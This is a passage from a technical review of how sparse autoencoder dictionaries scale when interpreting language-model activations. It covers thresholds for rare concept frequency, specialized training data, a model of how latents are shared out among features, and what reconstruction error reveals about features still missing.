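If the threshold stays near 1/N_alive, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including one dedicated to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is 85 times as many as the widest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had. If 65 percent of the latents were again dead, the dictionary would need about 2.9 billion in total.

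The estimate is rough because it extends a trend from three dictionaries of one model. If "slightly below" 1/N_alive means anywhere from half of that value to all of it, the threshold could fall as slowly as N_alive^−0.7 or as quickly as N_alive^−1.3. At those rates, a dictionary would need between about 200 million and 6 billion live latents.

Templeton and colleagues suggested that Zipf's law might explain the trend. If an SAE assigned latents to concepts strictly in order of frequency, the last concept to get one would have rank N_alive, and under Zipf's law its frequency would be proportional to 1/N_alive. However, common features may take several latents each. Michaud and colleagues model training as dividing N latents among features.

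Templeton and colleagues also predicted that the training data needed would grow in proportion to the number of latents. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) partly tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They fixed the total number of training tokens at 1.28 billion and varied how many were distinct, repeating the smaller sets to make up the total. They then looked for the smallest set that could train an autoencoder to explain almost as much of the activation variance as the best run did.

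| Width | Distinct tokens needed | Distinct tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|
| 16k | 20–40 million | 1,200–2,400 |
| 32k | 40–80 million | 1,200–2,400 |
| 64k | 80–160 million | 1,200–2,400 |
| 128k | 160–320 million | 1,200–2,400 |

The requirement doubles with each doubling of the width, as Templeton and colleagues expected. A concept with a frequency of 1/N would appear about 1,200 to 2,400 times in such a set. The exact doubling partly reflects the sizes tested, which were mostly factors of two apart. With 640 million tokens, the two widest dictionaries needed the same amount, probably because the widest had not finished training.

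This trend is steeper than those Gao and colleagues found, which had exponents of about 0.6, but they counted all training tokens, while this experiment counted only distinct ones. Repeating text trains an SAE more on the concepts in that text but doesn't add new ones.

Explained variance is also a weak test of whether a dictionary has learned rare concepts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data for three language models. With more data, separate training runs continued to agree better on individual latents, while measures of the SAE's overall behavior followed a different trend. A dictionary may therefore need more data to learn a stable latent for a rare concept than to reconstruct activations well.

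### Tests on artificial data and text embeddings

Researchers can use artificial data to check the role of frequency without counting names. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. The SAEs had a target L0 of 20 and 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature. When some features were more common than others, every SAE design tested captured only the most common ones.

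Having enough latents was therefore not sufficient to recover rare features. But with 20 active features in only 100 dimensions, interference is severe, so rare features may have been harder to recover than in a language model.

*Position* (2025), which argues that SAEs should learn the same latents in every training run, reports a related experiment with clusters of features whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. Almost all the latents went to the most common clusters. This is a problem for the simple account in which each concept gets one latent in order of frequency. A second or third latent for a common cluster can reduce the error more than the first latent for a rare one.

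Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved that sufficiently common features are recovered even when the dictionary is too small for all of them. Let p_i be the fraction of inputs on which feature i is active, and number the features from most to least common. A dictionary of m latents is guaranteed to recover feature i if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

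where M is the total number of features and C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. The sum is the combined frequency of all the features ranked below m. The proof assumes that the features do not always occur together, that the SAE comes close to the lowest possible error, and that its L0 matches the number of features active on each input.

The theorem is consistent with the direction of the Claude 3 Sonnet result but does not imply the 1/N_alive rule. If frequencies fall with rank r as r^−α, with α > 1, the guaranteed threshold falls as m^−(α−1), which is 1/m for α = 2 but only 1/√m for α = 1.5. For exact Zipf frequencies (α = 1), the sum falls too slowly to guarantee much. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

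They tested the theory on two models that turn whole texts into embeddings, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 percent of the decoder directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every wider one, and latents that fired more often were more likely to persist. The wider dictionaries had about as many broad latents as the narrower ones, plus a longer tail of specific ones. This fits the idea that added width mainly provides latents for less common concepts, although the firing rates here are fractions of texts, not tokens.

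Peng and colleagues also checked labeled concepts in three hierarchies: the first letters of words, geographic places and biological species. For each concept, they found the single latent that identified it best and scored that latent on new examples. Average scores at every level, from broad categories to specific ones, were highest in dictionaries with 65,000 or 131,000 latents.

A common concept can lose its latent at an intermediate dictionary width and regain one at a larger width. For the prefix "a", the best latent in a 512-latent dictionary fired on at least 88 percent of examples in each of four groups: "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best one fired on every "ah" example but on only 24 to 39 percent of examples in each of the other groups. With 131,072 latents, the best one fired on at least 93 percent of examples in each group.

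However, L0 rose from 32 in the narrower dictionaries to 128 in the widest. When Peng and colleagues raised L0 to 128 in the narrower dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. So a concept's chance of having a dedicated latent depends on L0 as well as on the concept's frequency and the number of live latents. The Claude 3 Sonnet study did not vary L0 independently, so its results cannot separate these effects.

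### SAEs trained on specialized text

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet on text very similar to the language model's training data, so they could not tell in which dataset a concept's frequency mattered. A rare concept might lack a latent because it appeared too seldom in the SAE's data, or because the language model had never formed a clear representation of it.

In September 2024, Anthropic reported that even its largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had few latents for a narrow safety-related topic. After researchers added synthetic text on that topic to the SAE's training data, they found more specific latents for it. The language model had not changed, so it must already have represented some of the detail that the original dictionary missed. Anthropic presented this result as preliminary and described only a few latents.

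In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) took an SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B and continued training one copy on general web text and another on web passages selected for their similarity to physics papers. For each latent, they listed the ten tokens whose probability it raised most. At an L0 of 100, the lists from the physics SAE included a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers. These lists show what latents make the model more likely to write, which is not quite the same as what they detect.

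Medical text gave similar results. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 activations from about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. Their SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than Google's general-purpose ones. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the inner ear, while examples from a general SAE with 32,000 latents included ones for "often", "get" and "a" or "an". These examples were selected, so they don't show how many medical concepts each dictionary covered.

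A small specialized dictionary can also supplement a general one. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025), Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues left a general SAE unchanged and trained 1,024 extra latents on the errors it made on one kind of text. The table shows the share of variance explained before and after they added these latents.

| Text | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | Qwen 2.5 7B, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
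|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| UN debates | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The extra latents raised L0 by about 5 on the specialized text and changed explained variance on general text by less than 1 percent. Training 1,024 new latents as part of the original dictionary worked equally well on the UN debates, which suggests the choice of text mattered more than the method.

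If the threshold depends on frequency in the SAE's training data, training on specialized text would capture rare concepts with a much smaller dictionary than training on general text. For example, if a concept appears once in a billion tokens of general text but once in a million tokens of a specialized collection, then under the 1/N_alive rule the SAE would need about a million live latents instead of a billion. These experiments support the direction of this prediction but not its size, because none of them measured a threshold frequency.

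How often a concept appears in the language model's own training data probably matters too. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. Models were more likely to represent a relation linearly if its subjects and objects often appeared together in the training data. Oversampling a concept when training the SAE cannot help if the language model never learned to represent it.

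## A model of how latents are shared out among features

A common feature can get several latents before a rare one gets its first. Michaud and colleagues modeled this as the problem of dividing N latents among the features to give the lowest loss. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, had already solved the same problem for a neural network dividing its capacity among the subtasks in its data.

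How latents are shared out among features depends on two exponents, α and β. α describes how quickly features become rarer down the ranking, and β describes how quickly the loss on one feature falls as that feature gets more latents. If α is smaller than β, the number of features with a latent grows in proportion to the width. If β is smaller than α, most of the added latents go to features that already have some.

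### Splitting the loss by feature

The model rests on three assumptions about the SAE:

1. Each latent fires only when one particular feature is present.
2. The latent's decoder column lies in the subspace that this feature occupies. A feature whose values form a circle, for example, occupies a plane.
3. The subspaces of different features are perpendicular.

The squared errors on different features then add up, by Pythagoras's theorem. An L1 or L0 penalty is already a sum over latents, so it splits in the same way. The average loss becomes

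$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here p_i is the fraction of tokens on which feature i is present, not the firing rate of a latent. The number of latents assigned to the feature is n_i, and L_i(n_i) is the lowest average loss (reconstruction error plus penalty) they can achieve on those tokens.

Real SAEs violate these assumptions to some degree. A model that stores more features than it has dimensions cannot keep them all perpendicular, and absorption makes a latent's firing depend on more than one feature. TopK also makes a latent's firing depend on the other features present, because only k latents can fire on each token.

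Michaud and colleagues add two simplifications. Feature frequencies follow a power law, and every feature has the same loss curve:

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$$

Brill's derivation also assumes unlimited training data, unlimited computation and perfect optimization.

### One latent per feature

Suppose first that every feature is a single direction. One latent captures it completely and a second adds nothing. The best allocation gives one latent to each of the N most common features, since moving a latent to a rarer feature would always raise the loss. The remaining loss comes from the features without a latent:

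$$\sum_{i>N} p_i \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

With α = 0.5, making the dictionary ten times wider reduces this loss by a factor of 3.2. The rarest feature with a latent has a frequency proportional to N^−(1+α), or 1/N under Zipf's law (α = 0).

### When extra latents keep helping

On a feature manifold, a second or hundredth latent can still reduce the error, because each latent then has a smaller piece to cover. If the loss on a feature falls as n^−β, one more latent on feature i lowers the total loss by about

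$$\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$$

In the best allocation, this gain is the same for every feature that has latents. Otherwise, moving a latent from a feature with a small gain to one with a larger gain would lower the loss. Setting the gains equal gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

A smaller β gives common features a larger share of the latents. If one feature is eight times as common as another, it gets 2.8 times as many latents when β = 1 and 7.2 times as many when β = 0.05. With a small β, the loss on the common feature falls slowly as latents are added, so there is still loss for further latents to remove.

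Let D be the rank of the last feature that gets a latent. It has about one, so n_i = (D/i)^γ and the total is

$$N = D^{\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}$$

When α < β, γ is below 1 and the sum keeps growing with D. For large dictionaries,

$$D \approx \frac{\beta-\alpha}{1+\beta}\, N$$

so the number of features found is a fixed share of the width. Michaud and colleagues call this regime benign. When β < α, γ is above 1 and the sum levels off at a constant, ζ(γ). Then

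$$D \approx \left(\frac{N}{\zeta(\gamma)}\right)^{1/\gamma} \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

and the share of latents that find a new feature shrinks toward zero. They call this regime pathological.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 1.05/1.5 = 0.7, so multiplying the width by ten multiplies the number of features found by about five. The table gives the number of features found in three cases, calculated by adding up the allocation directly.

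| Width | One latent per feature | α = 0.5, β = 1 | α = 0.5, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,800 | 310 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 260,000 | 7,500 |
| 100 million | 100 million | 25 million | 190,000 |

Michaud and colleagues report a simulation in which 100 million latents found 3 million features, or one for every 33 latents. Such counts depend on the two exponents and also on how much a feature's first latent reduces the loss. The last column assumes that this reduction is no more than the power law implies. If the first latent instead removed half of the loss on its feature, and later ones reduced the remainder as n^−0.05, 100 million latents would find about 1.4 million features. Making the dictionary ten times wider would still increase the number of features found only about fivefold.

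At the boundary between the regimes, where α = β, the number of features found grows as N divided by a logarithm. Brill's theory of data places neural networks at this boundary. It treats data as randomly connected clusters, each a subtask to learn. Cluster sizes fall as the inverse square of their rank at the point where very large clusters first appear, so α = 1, and a network of ReLU units has a β of at least 1. With 100 million latents and α = β, the formula gives about 6 million features.

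Brill tested the predicted allocation on simulated clusters by trying 2,000 random ways of dividing 500 units of capacity. The best divisions were close to the predicted one. However, the predictor was given the cluster each data point belonged to, while an SAE has to learn its features. The experiment therefore supports the mathematics behind the optimal allocation but does not show that SAE training reaches it.

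In the pathological case, the most common features also get an implausibly large share of the latents. With α = 0.5, β = 0.05 and 100 million latents, the most common feature would get 34 percent of the dictionary and the top ten 71 percent. Real feature frequencies probably level off at the top of the ranking, which would spread the latents over more features but not remove the concentration.

Not all features have to behave this way. Suppose that most features need only one latent, but a few common ones have losses that keep falling as n^−β, with β below α. Each latent goes where it removes the most loss, so in a very wide dictionary those few features would still take most of the latents. The number of features found would again grow as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). The growth rate therefore depends mainly on whether the loss on a common feature ever stops falling.

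### How tiling changes firing rates

Michaud and colleagues derived the number of features found, not the firing rates of the latents. The rates follow from their allocation with a little more algebra, which is not in their paper. Suppose that the latents on a feature tile it evenly, with exactly one firing whenever the feature is present. Each then fires at a rate of

$$\frac{p_i}{n_i} \propto p_i^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

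A common feature is divided among more latents than a rare one, so the latents' firing rates differ much less than the features' frequencies do. If one feature is 1,000 times as common as another, each of its latents fires 32 times as often as each of the other's when β = 1, but only 1.4 times as often when β = 0.05.

Tiling therefore flattens the rank-frequency curve overall. In the dictionary of 1 million latents with α = 0.5 and β = 1, the features found differ in frequency by up to a factor of about 130 million, but their latents differ in firing rate by up to a factor of only about 11,500. The average slope on logarithmic axes is −1.5 for the features and about −0.7 for the latents.

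The flattened curve starts with a plateau, because the 11,500 tiles of the most common feature all fire at the same rate. It then falls steeply, because most of the features are in the last tenfold range of ranks. The slope between two chosen ranks could therefore be steeper or shallower than the average slope.

These rates depend on how many of a feature's tiles fire together. If two tiles fired together for each feature, all the rates would double and the slope would stay the same. If more tiles fired together on common features than on rare ones, the curve would flatten less.

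### Why the threshold cannot tell the regimes apart

The frequency of the last feature to get a latent also follows from the allocation, although this result, too, goes beyond the paper. That frequency is proportional to D^−(1+α). In the benign regime, D grows as N, so the frequency falls as N^−(1+α). In the pathological regime, D grows more slowly and the frequency falls as N^−(1+β). Both cases fit a single formula:

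$$p_D \propto N^{-(1+\min(\alpha,\beta))}$$

A threshold that falls roughly as 1/N_alive, like the one measured in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, implies that the smaller exponent is close to zero, but either exponent could be the smaller one. The table compares the predictions of two very different settings for the 11.4-fold increase in live latents from the narrowest of those dictionaries to the widest.

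| Setting | Regime | Growth in features found | Fall in threshold frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, β = 0.5 | Benign | 11-fold | 14-fold |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.05 | Pathological | 5.5-fold | 13-fold |

The second dictionary misses about half of the new features that the first one finds, but the difference between the thresholds is too small to detect in a study of a few hundred concepts.

If the threshold fell no faster than N_alive^−1.3, the steepest decline that the published description allows, then the smaller of α and β is at most about 0.3.

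Training data leads to a similar limit. The amount of distinct text has to grow as N^(1+min(α,β)) for the last feature to appear in it a fixed number of times. In the experiment by Koriagin and colleagues, whose scaling law drops the assumption of unlimited data, the amount of distinct text grew in proportion to the width, which again suggests that min(α,β) is near zero. But they measured explained variance, which depends little on the rarest features.

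### How many latents one feature can absorb

To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on one artificial manifold at a time. When the data points lay on the surface of a sphere, the loss kept falling as the dictionary grew. On high-dimensional spheres, the SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents without the loss levelling off. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents.

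The result changed when the points also varied in their distance from the center, as they would if a feature could vary in strength. The loss then stopped falling at about 2d latents, where d is the number of dimensions the feature occupies. The SAE had probably learned two latents per axis, one for each direction, since a latent cannot take negative values. Michaud and colleagues consider this setting more realistic, and probably the strongest argument against the pathological regime.

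If every feature saturates in this way, additional latents have to go to new features. With eight dimensions and 16 latents per feature, a dictionary of 1 million latents would represent about 62,500 features, and one ten times as wide would represent ten times as many. Each latent would fire on roughly half of the tokens where its feature is present, however common the feature is, so the firing rates would not flatten.

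The saturation probably occurs because the encoder compares each match with a fixed threshold. If the vectors range in length from 0.5 to 2, a threshold low enough to detect a vector of length 0.5 pointing straight along a latent's direction also lets through vectors of length 2 that point up to 75 degrees away. The latent therefore cannot respond only to a small patch.

This explanation applies to the two designs that Michaud and colleagues tested, ReLU and JumpReLU. In a TopK SAE, a latent fires only when it is among the k most active, so it can respond to a narrow range of angles whatever the length of the vector. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) mapped which latent fired most strongly around the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B, and found that TopK latents divided the space by angle while L1 latents divided it along straight boundaries.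 TopK dictionaries might therefore tile features that saturate under the other designs.

Michaud and colleagues were also unsure about features that have few dimensions of their own but curve through many dimensions of the activation space. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) varied dimension and curvature separately on 150 artificial manifolds. On each manifold, they trained TopK SAEs (k = 32) with 256 to 4,096 latents. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly, so further latents could add little. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions alone explained 82 percent of the variation in how quickly error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9 percent. Curvature better predicted the error left at 4,096 latents, explaining 51 percent of the variation compared with 23 percent for dimension. Strongly curved features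 could therefore keep taking up latents for longer than the saturation result suggests.

The measured β of 0.05 may also be too low for the purpose. As defined in the model, L includes the sparsity penalty, and no number of latents can bring that penalty to zero without giving up the reconstruction. Zaher and colleagues point out that a power law fitted without such a constant underestimates the true rate. For example, the curve

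$$L(n) = 0.34 + n^{-0.5}$$

has an apparent slope of only −0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. The constant does not affect where the next latent should go, because only the falling part of the loss matters for that. An SAE with this curve would divide its latents as if β were 0.5. With α = 0.5, that moves it from deep in the pathological regime to the boundary.

### Looking for tiles in trained dictionaries

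If many latents tile one manifold, their decoder columns should be close together. Michaud and colleagues therefore computed the cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbor in SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The similarities were well above those between random directions, but few were extremely high.

Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor. In one with 262,000 latents, Michaud and colleagues found that the neighbor of each such latent was dead: it never fired in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters. A pair with one dead latent does not tile a manifold, but the researchers wondered whether training had begun to tile one and then killed latents that came too close together.

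By contrast, a meaningful fraction of the latents in a 7,680-latent SAE on the image model Inception-v1 had a very similar neighbor. These could be tiles, or they could be duplicates, since an L1 penalty does little to discourage duplicates.

Extreme similarity is a demanding test for tiling, because latents can tile a manifold without being that similar. If twelve latents are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbors are 30 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.87. Bhalla and colleagues tested whether decoder similarity could group latents by manifold, using the three most relevant latents for each of three manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B (colors, days of the week and temperature). It failed to group the nine latents correctly. Measures based on which latents fire together, or avoid firing together, worked much better. The Gemma result is therefore evidence against dense tiling, with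 hundreds of latents in a small region, but not against tiling with a few dozen.

The same study, by Bhalla and colleagues, gives the most direct evidence on how language-model SAEs represent manifolds. They distinguish three cases. In shattering, separate latents cover separate pieces of the manifold, as the tiling calculation assumes. In compact capture, a small fixed set of latents spans the whole manifold, as in the saturated case. In dilution, which lies between the two, many latents cover overlapping pieces.

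They first trained SAEs with 512 latents on artificial mixtures of 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices. Compact capture was best at a k of about 4, which was also the sparsity of the data. The manifolds shattered at smaller k and became diluted at larger k, so how an SAE represents a manifold can depend on L0 as well as width.

SAEs of five designs were trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. They showed dilution, in that reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than the manifold has dimensions. On the manifold for years, most SAEs had some latents for the final digit, each firing on one year in every ten, and others for the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this work took place, describes a temperature manifold with a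 latent for cold weather at one end and one for extreme heat at the other.

Dilution fits neither version of the model neatly. A latent for years ending in 7 fires on about a tenth of the years, whatever the decade, so it is rarer than the feature as a whole but does not cover one small region. Ten latents for the final digit and ten for the decade can together identify 100 years, while separate tiles would take 100 latents. Features that an SAE can break down like this would use fewer latents than the tiling calculation predicts. Bhalla and colleagues did not report how the number of latents per manifold grows with width, which is needed to estimate β.

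### Reading α from the rank-frequency curve

The other exponent is equally uncertain. Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate α from their two Gemma Scope slopes, −0.74 with 16,000 latents and −0.57 with 32,000. They wrote that these slopes would imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature.

That reading conflicts with the model's formula. Feature frequencies fall as i^−(1+α), so the slope should equal −(1+α), not −α. Slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 then give α = −0.26 and α = −0.43, but the derivation requires α to be positive. With a negative α, the frequencies of infinitely many features would add up to infinity, so the power law would have to end somewhere.

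If latents matched features one to one, a negative α would put these SAEs in the benign regime, since α would be below any positive β. But that match is doubtful, and Michaud and colleagues note that tiling, absorption and latents for combinations of features could all distort the relationship between latent rates and feature frequencies. For instance, with α = 0.5 and β = 1, the tiling calculation gives latent rates with slopes of −1.1 and −0.8 between ranks 100 and 10,000 at the same widths, although the feature frequencies have a slope of −1.5.

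We may learn little about features from the change in slope between the two widths. Rank 10,000 is about 60 percent of the way through the narrower dictionary but only 30 percent of the way through the wider one, where the curve has not yet bent down as far. If firing rates followed a log-normal distribution with a spread of about half a decade at both widths, the slopes would be close to −0.73 and −0.58, almost exactly as measured.

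However, the Gemma slopes are hard to reconcile with extreme tiling. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the highest firing rate in a dictionary of 16,000 latents would be only about 1.5 times the lowest, but the measured rates fall 30-fold between ranks 100 and 10,000 alone.

Other SAEs have steeper curves. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on the second layer of Gemma 2 2B. The slopes in the middle of the curves were between −1.00 and −1.20, and were slightly shallower in wider dictionaries. The rates dropped sharply in the tail. They raised k in proportion to the width, from 64 to 256, so the mean firing rate was the same in all three SAEs. They measured rates on only 100,000 tokens, which is too few to measure the rates of latents that fire less than once in 100,000 tokens.

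*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fixed in advance how many tokens each latent could fire on. Setting these numbers according to Zipf's law preserved the language model's performance more than 10 percent better, on a standard measure, than giving every latent the same number. This is evidence that feature frequencies are uneven, but a comparison with a uniform distribution cannot determine α precisely.

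*Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) fitted power laws to the share of images on which each latent fires. Across seven image collections, including birds, cars and food, the slopes ranged from −1.20 to −2.32. This measure counts an image once even if the latent fires on many parts of it, so these slopes are not directly comparable with those for rates per token.

Michaud and colleagues also offer a "highly speculative" estimate of α that doesn't use latents. If features are the units that a language model learns one by one as it grows, α should equal the exponent with which the model's loss falls as parameters are added. Published values of this exponent are 0.07 and 0.34. Brill warns that a model's effective capacity may grow more slowly than its parameter count. Under one conversion he considers, an exponent of about 0.35 would correspond to an α of 0.9.

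| Evidence | Slope of the curve | α, if each latent matches one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 32,000 latents | −0.57 | −0.43 |
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | −0.74 | −0.26 |
| Peter and Søgaard, Gemma 2 2B | −1.00 to −1.20 | 0 to 0.20 |
| *Visual Words Meet BM25*, images | −1.20 to −2.32 | 0.20 to 1.32 |
| Language-model scaling exponents | Not applicable | 0.07 to 0.34, or up to 0.9 after conversion |

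The limit that the threshold measurements place on β depends on α. If α were between 0.5 and 0.7, β would have to be 0.3 or less to match the Claude 3 Sonnet results, and those dictionaries would be in the pathological regime. If α is closer to 0.1, as the slopes from Peter and Søgaard suggest, the same results are compatible with any β, and a β above 0.1 would be enough for the number of features found to keep pace with the width.

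## What reconstruction error says about the latents still missing

Firing rates leave both α and β uncertain, but reconstruction error gives another way to look for missing features. If a feature has no latent, the SAE tends to make an error wherever the feature occurs. The total error therefore limits how much the missing features can contribute. However, other sources seem to account for much of the error that remains in wide dictionaries.

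### The joint fit in width and sparsity

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4 activations at many widths and values of k, continuing until the error stopped improving. They divided each error by the error from always predicting the average activation, so a value of 0.2 means that the SAE misses 20 percent of the variance. Their fit is

$$L(N,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln N - 0.042\,\ln k\,\ln N} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

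For any fixed k, this has the form

$$L = A\,N^{-a} + B, \qquad a = 0.017 + 0.042\ln k$$

The loss has a reducible part, A N^−a, which shrinks as the dictionary grows, and a floor, B, which does not depend on width. At k = 32, the exponent a is about 0.16, so each doubling of the width removes about 11 percent of the reducible part, and the floor is 0.20. At k = 128, the exponent is 0.22, so each doubling removes 14 percent, and the floor is 0.18.

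| Width | Reducible part, k = 32 | Total, k = 32 | Reducible part, k = 128 | Total, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

At k = 32, the floor makes up more than half of the error once the dictionary has about 240,000 latents. Halving the rest of the error takes a dictionary 71 times as wide, and lowering it to 0.01 would take tens of trillions of latents. The last row of the table is an extrapolation, because the 16-million-latent SAE had not converged and Gao and colleagues left it out of the series.

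The missing variance affects the language model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their widest SAE, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

The fit holds only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions, d. In GPT-2 Small (768 dimensions), the trends began to depart from the fit at around k = 256, where some SAEs switched to solutions with many densely firing latents. The fit also describes only one language model. Among models in the GPT-4 family, larger ones needed wider SAEs to reach the same error at k = 32, and their error fell more slowly as width increased.

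### Why there should be no floor

Gao and colleagues at first expected reconstruction error to have no floor, because an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly, even at k = 1. But including a floor made their fits substantially better.

The two facts are compatible if part of the error falls too slowly to notice. If activations filled all directions of a d-dimensional space evenly and each token had one active latent, the squared error would fall roughly as N^(−2/(d−1)), where N is the dictionary width. For d = 768, making the dictionary 1,000 times wider would reduce the error by only about 2 percent.

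Reconstruction error also falls slowly with width when SAEs are trained on unstructured noise. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with k = 32 on random 768-dimensional Gaussian vectors and found an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 Small activations. At those rates, a 1,000-fold increase in width would remove about 24 percent of the error for the noise and 83 percent for the activations. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure. The more structured ones would produce the steep part of the error curve, and the noise-like ones would look like a floor.

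Features that lie on curved manifolds could have the same effect. Near a given point, a small set of latents can reconstruct a flat approximation to the manifold, but the manifold bends away from it. With more latents, each flat piece can cover a smaller region, so the error keeps falling, though perhaps slowly.

Very rare features could also produce a floor, but only if a large, separate group of them were too rare for any of the fitted dictionaries to learn. Their contribution to the error would stay constant over the fitted widths and start to fall only at larger ones. If feature frequencies instead follow a single power law, the contribution of the missing features is also a power law in N. That is a straight line on logarithmic axes, whereas a floor would make the line bend.

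Such a group would have to be very large. If an average token contained just one of these features, and each had a frequency of at most 10⁻⁸, there would be at least 100 million of them. That is possible in a model like GPT-4, but the error curve alone is not enough to distinguish this case from noise or curvature.

The limit of k active latents per token may also contribute to the floor. If a token contains more than k features, an SAE with one latent per feature must leave some out, however wide it is. In the fit, quadrupling k lowers the floor by 11 percent, so at least part of the floor depends on k and is not fixed noise in the activations.

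### How much of the error is linear in the activation

Fitting a curve to the total error cannot separate these explanations, but the error vectors contain more information. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024, revised 2025) tested how well a linear function of the activation x could predict the error e = x − x̂. The paper used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with about 150,000 activations to fit each function and 97,000 to test it.

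The linear function explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. Predicting only the squared length of the error was easier, with 70 to 95 percent of the variance explained. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10 percent too short, but this shrinkage was not the main reason the error was predictable. Shrinkage alone would make the error point along x, and the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with x.

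Engels and colleagues interpret this using a model in which the error has three parts:

$$e = \text{features without a latent} + \text{dense part} + \text{error introduced by the SAE}$$

The dense part is anything in the activation x that is not a sparse sum of feature directions, such as noise. The SAE introduces error when its latents have slightly wrong directions or strengths. If the missing features lie in directions nearly perpendicular to the learned ones, a linear function can recover them from x. A linear function should be less accurate at predicting the introduced error, because an SAE is a nonlinear function of x.

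As the dictionary grew, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant at fixed L0 in the middle layers (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B). It fell somewhat with width in the other layers tested, although those layers had fewer SAEs to compare. At layer 20, the fitted floor for the total error was higher than the nonlinear part alone. Under the fitted model, the gap is dense structure that would remain even if every sparse feature had a latent.

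Further experiments suggest that the linear and nonlinear parts are different kinds of error. The researchers trained one SAE on the linear part of the errors of a 16,000-latent dictionary and another on the nonlinear part. The SAE for the linear part left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 percent for the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small, and they would probably be larger if the linear part consisted mainly of ordinary missing features and the nonlinear part contained none.

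Engels and colleagues also tested a better encoder by keeping the decoder fixed and using a slower search to choose the active latents for each token. This reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a poor choice of latents is probably not the main source of the nonlinear error.

The linearly predictable part of the error does not necessarily come from rare features. A feature that fires once per million activations would appear, on average, 0.15 times in the 150,000 activations used for fitting, so the linear function could not have learned its direction individually. The function can predict the contribution of such features only if many of them share directions that the SAE reconstructs poorly, but a dense component in those directions would be just as predictable.

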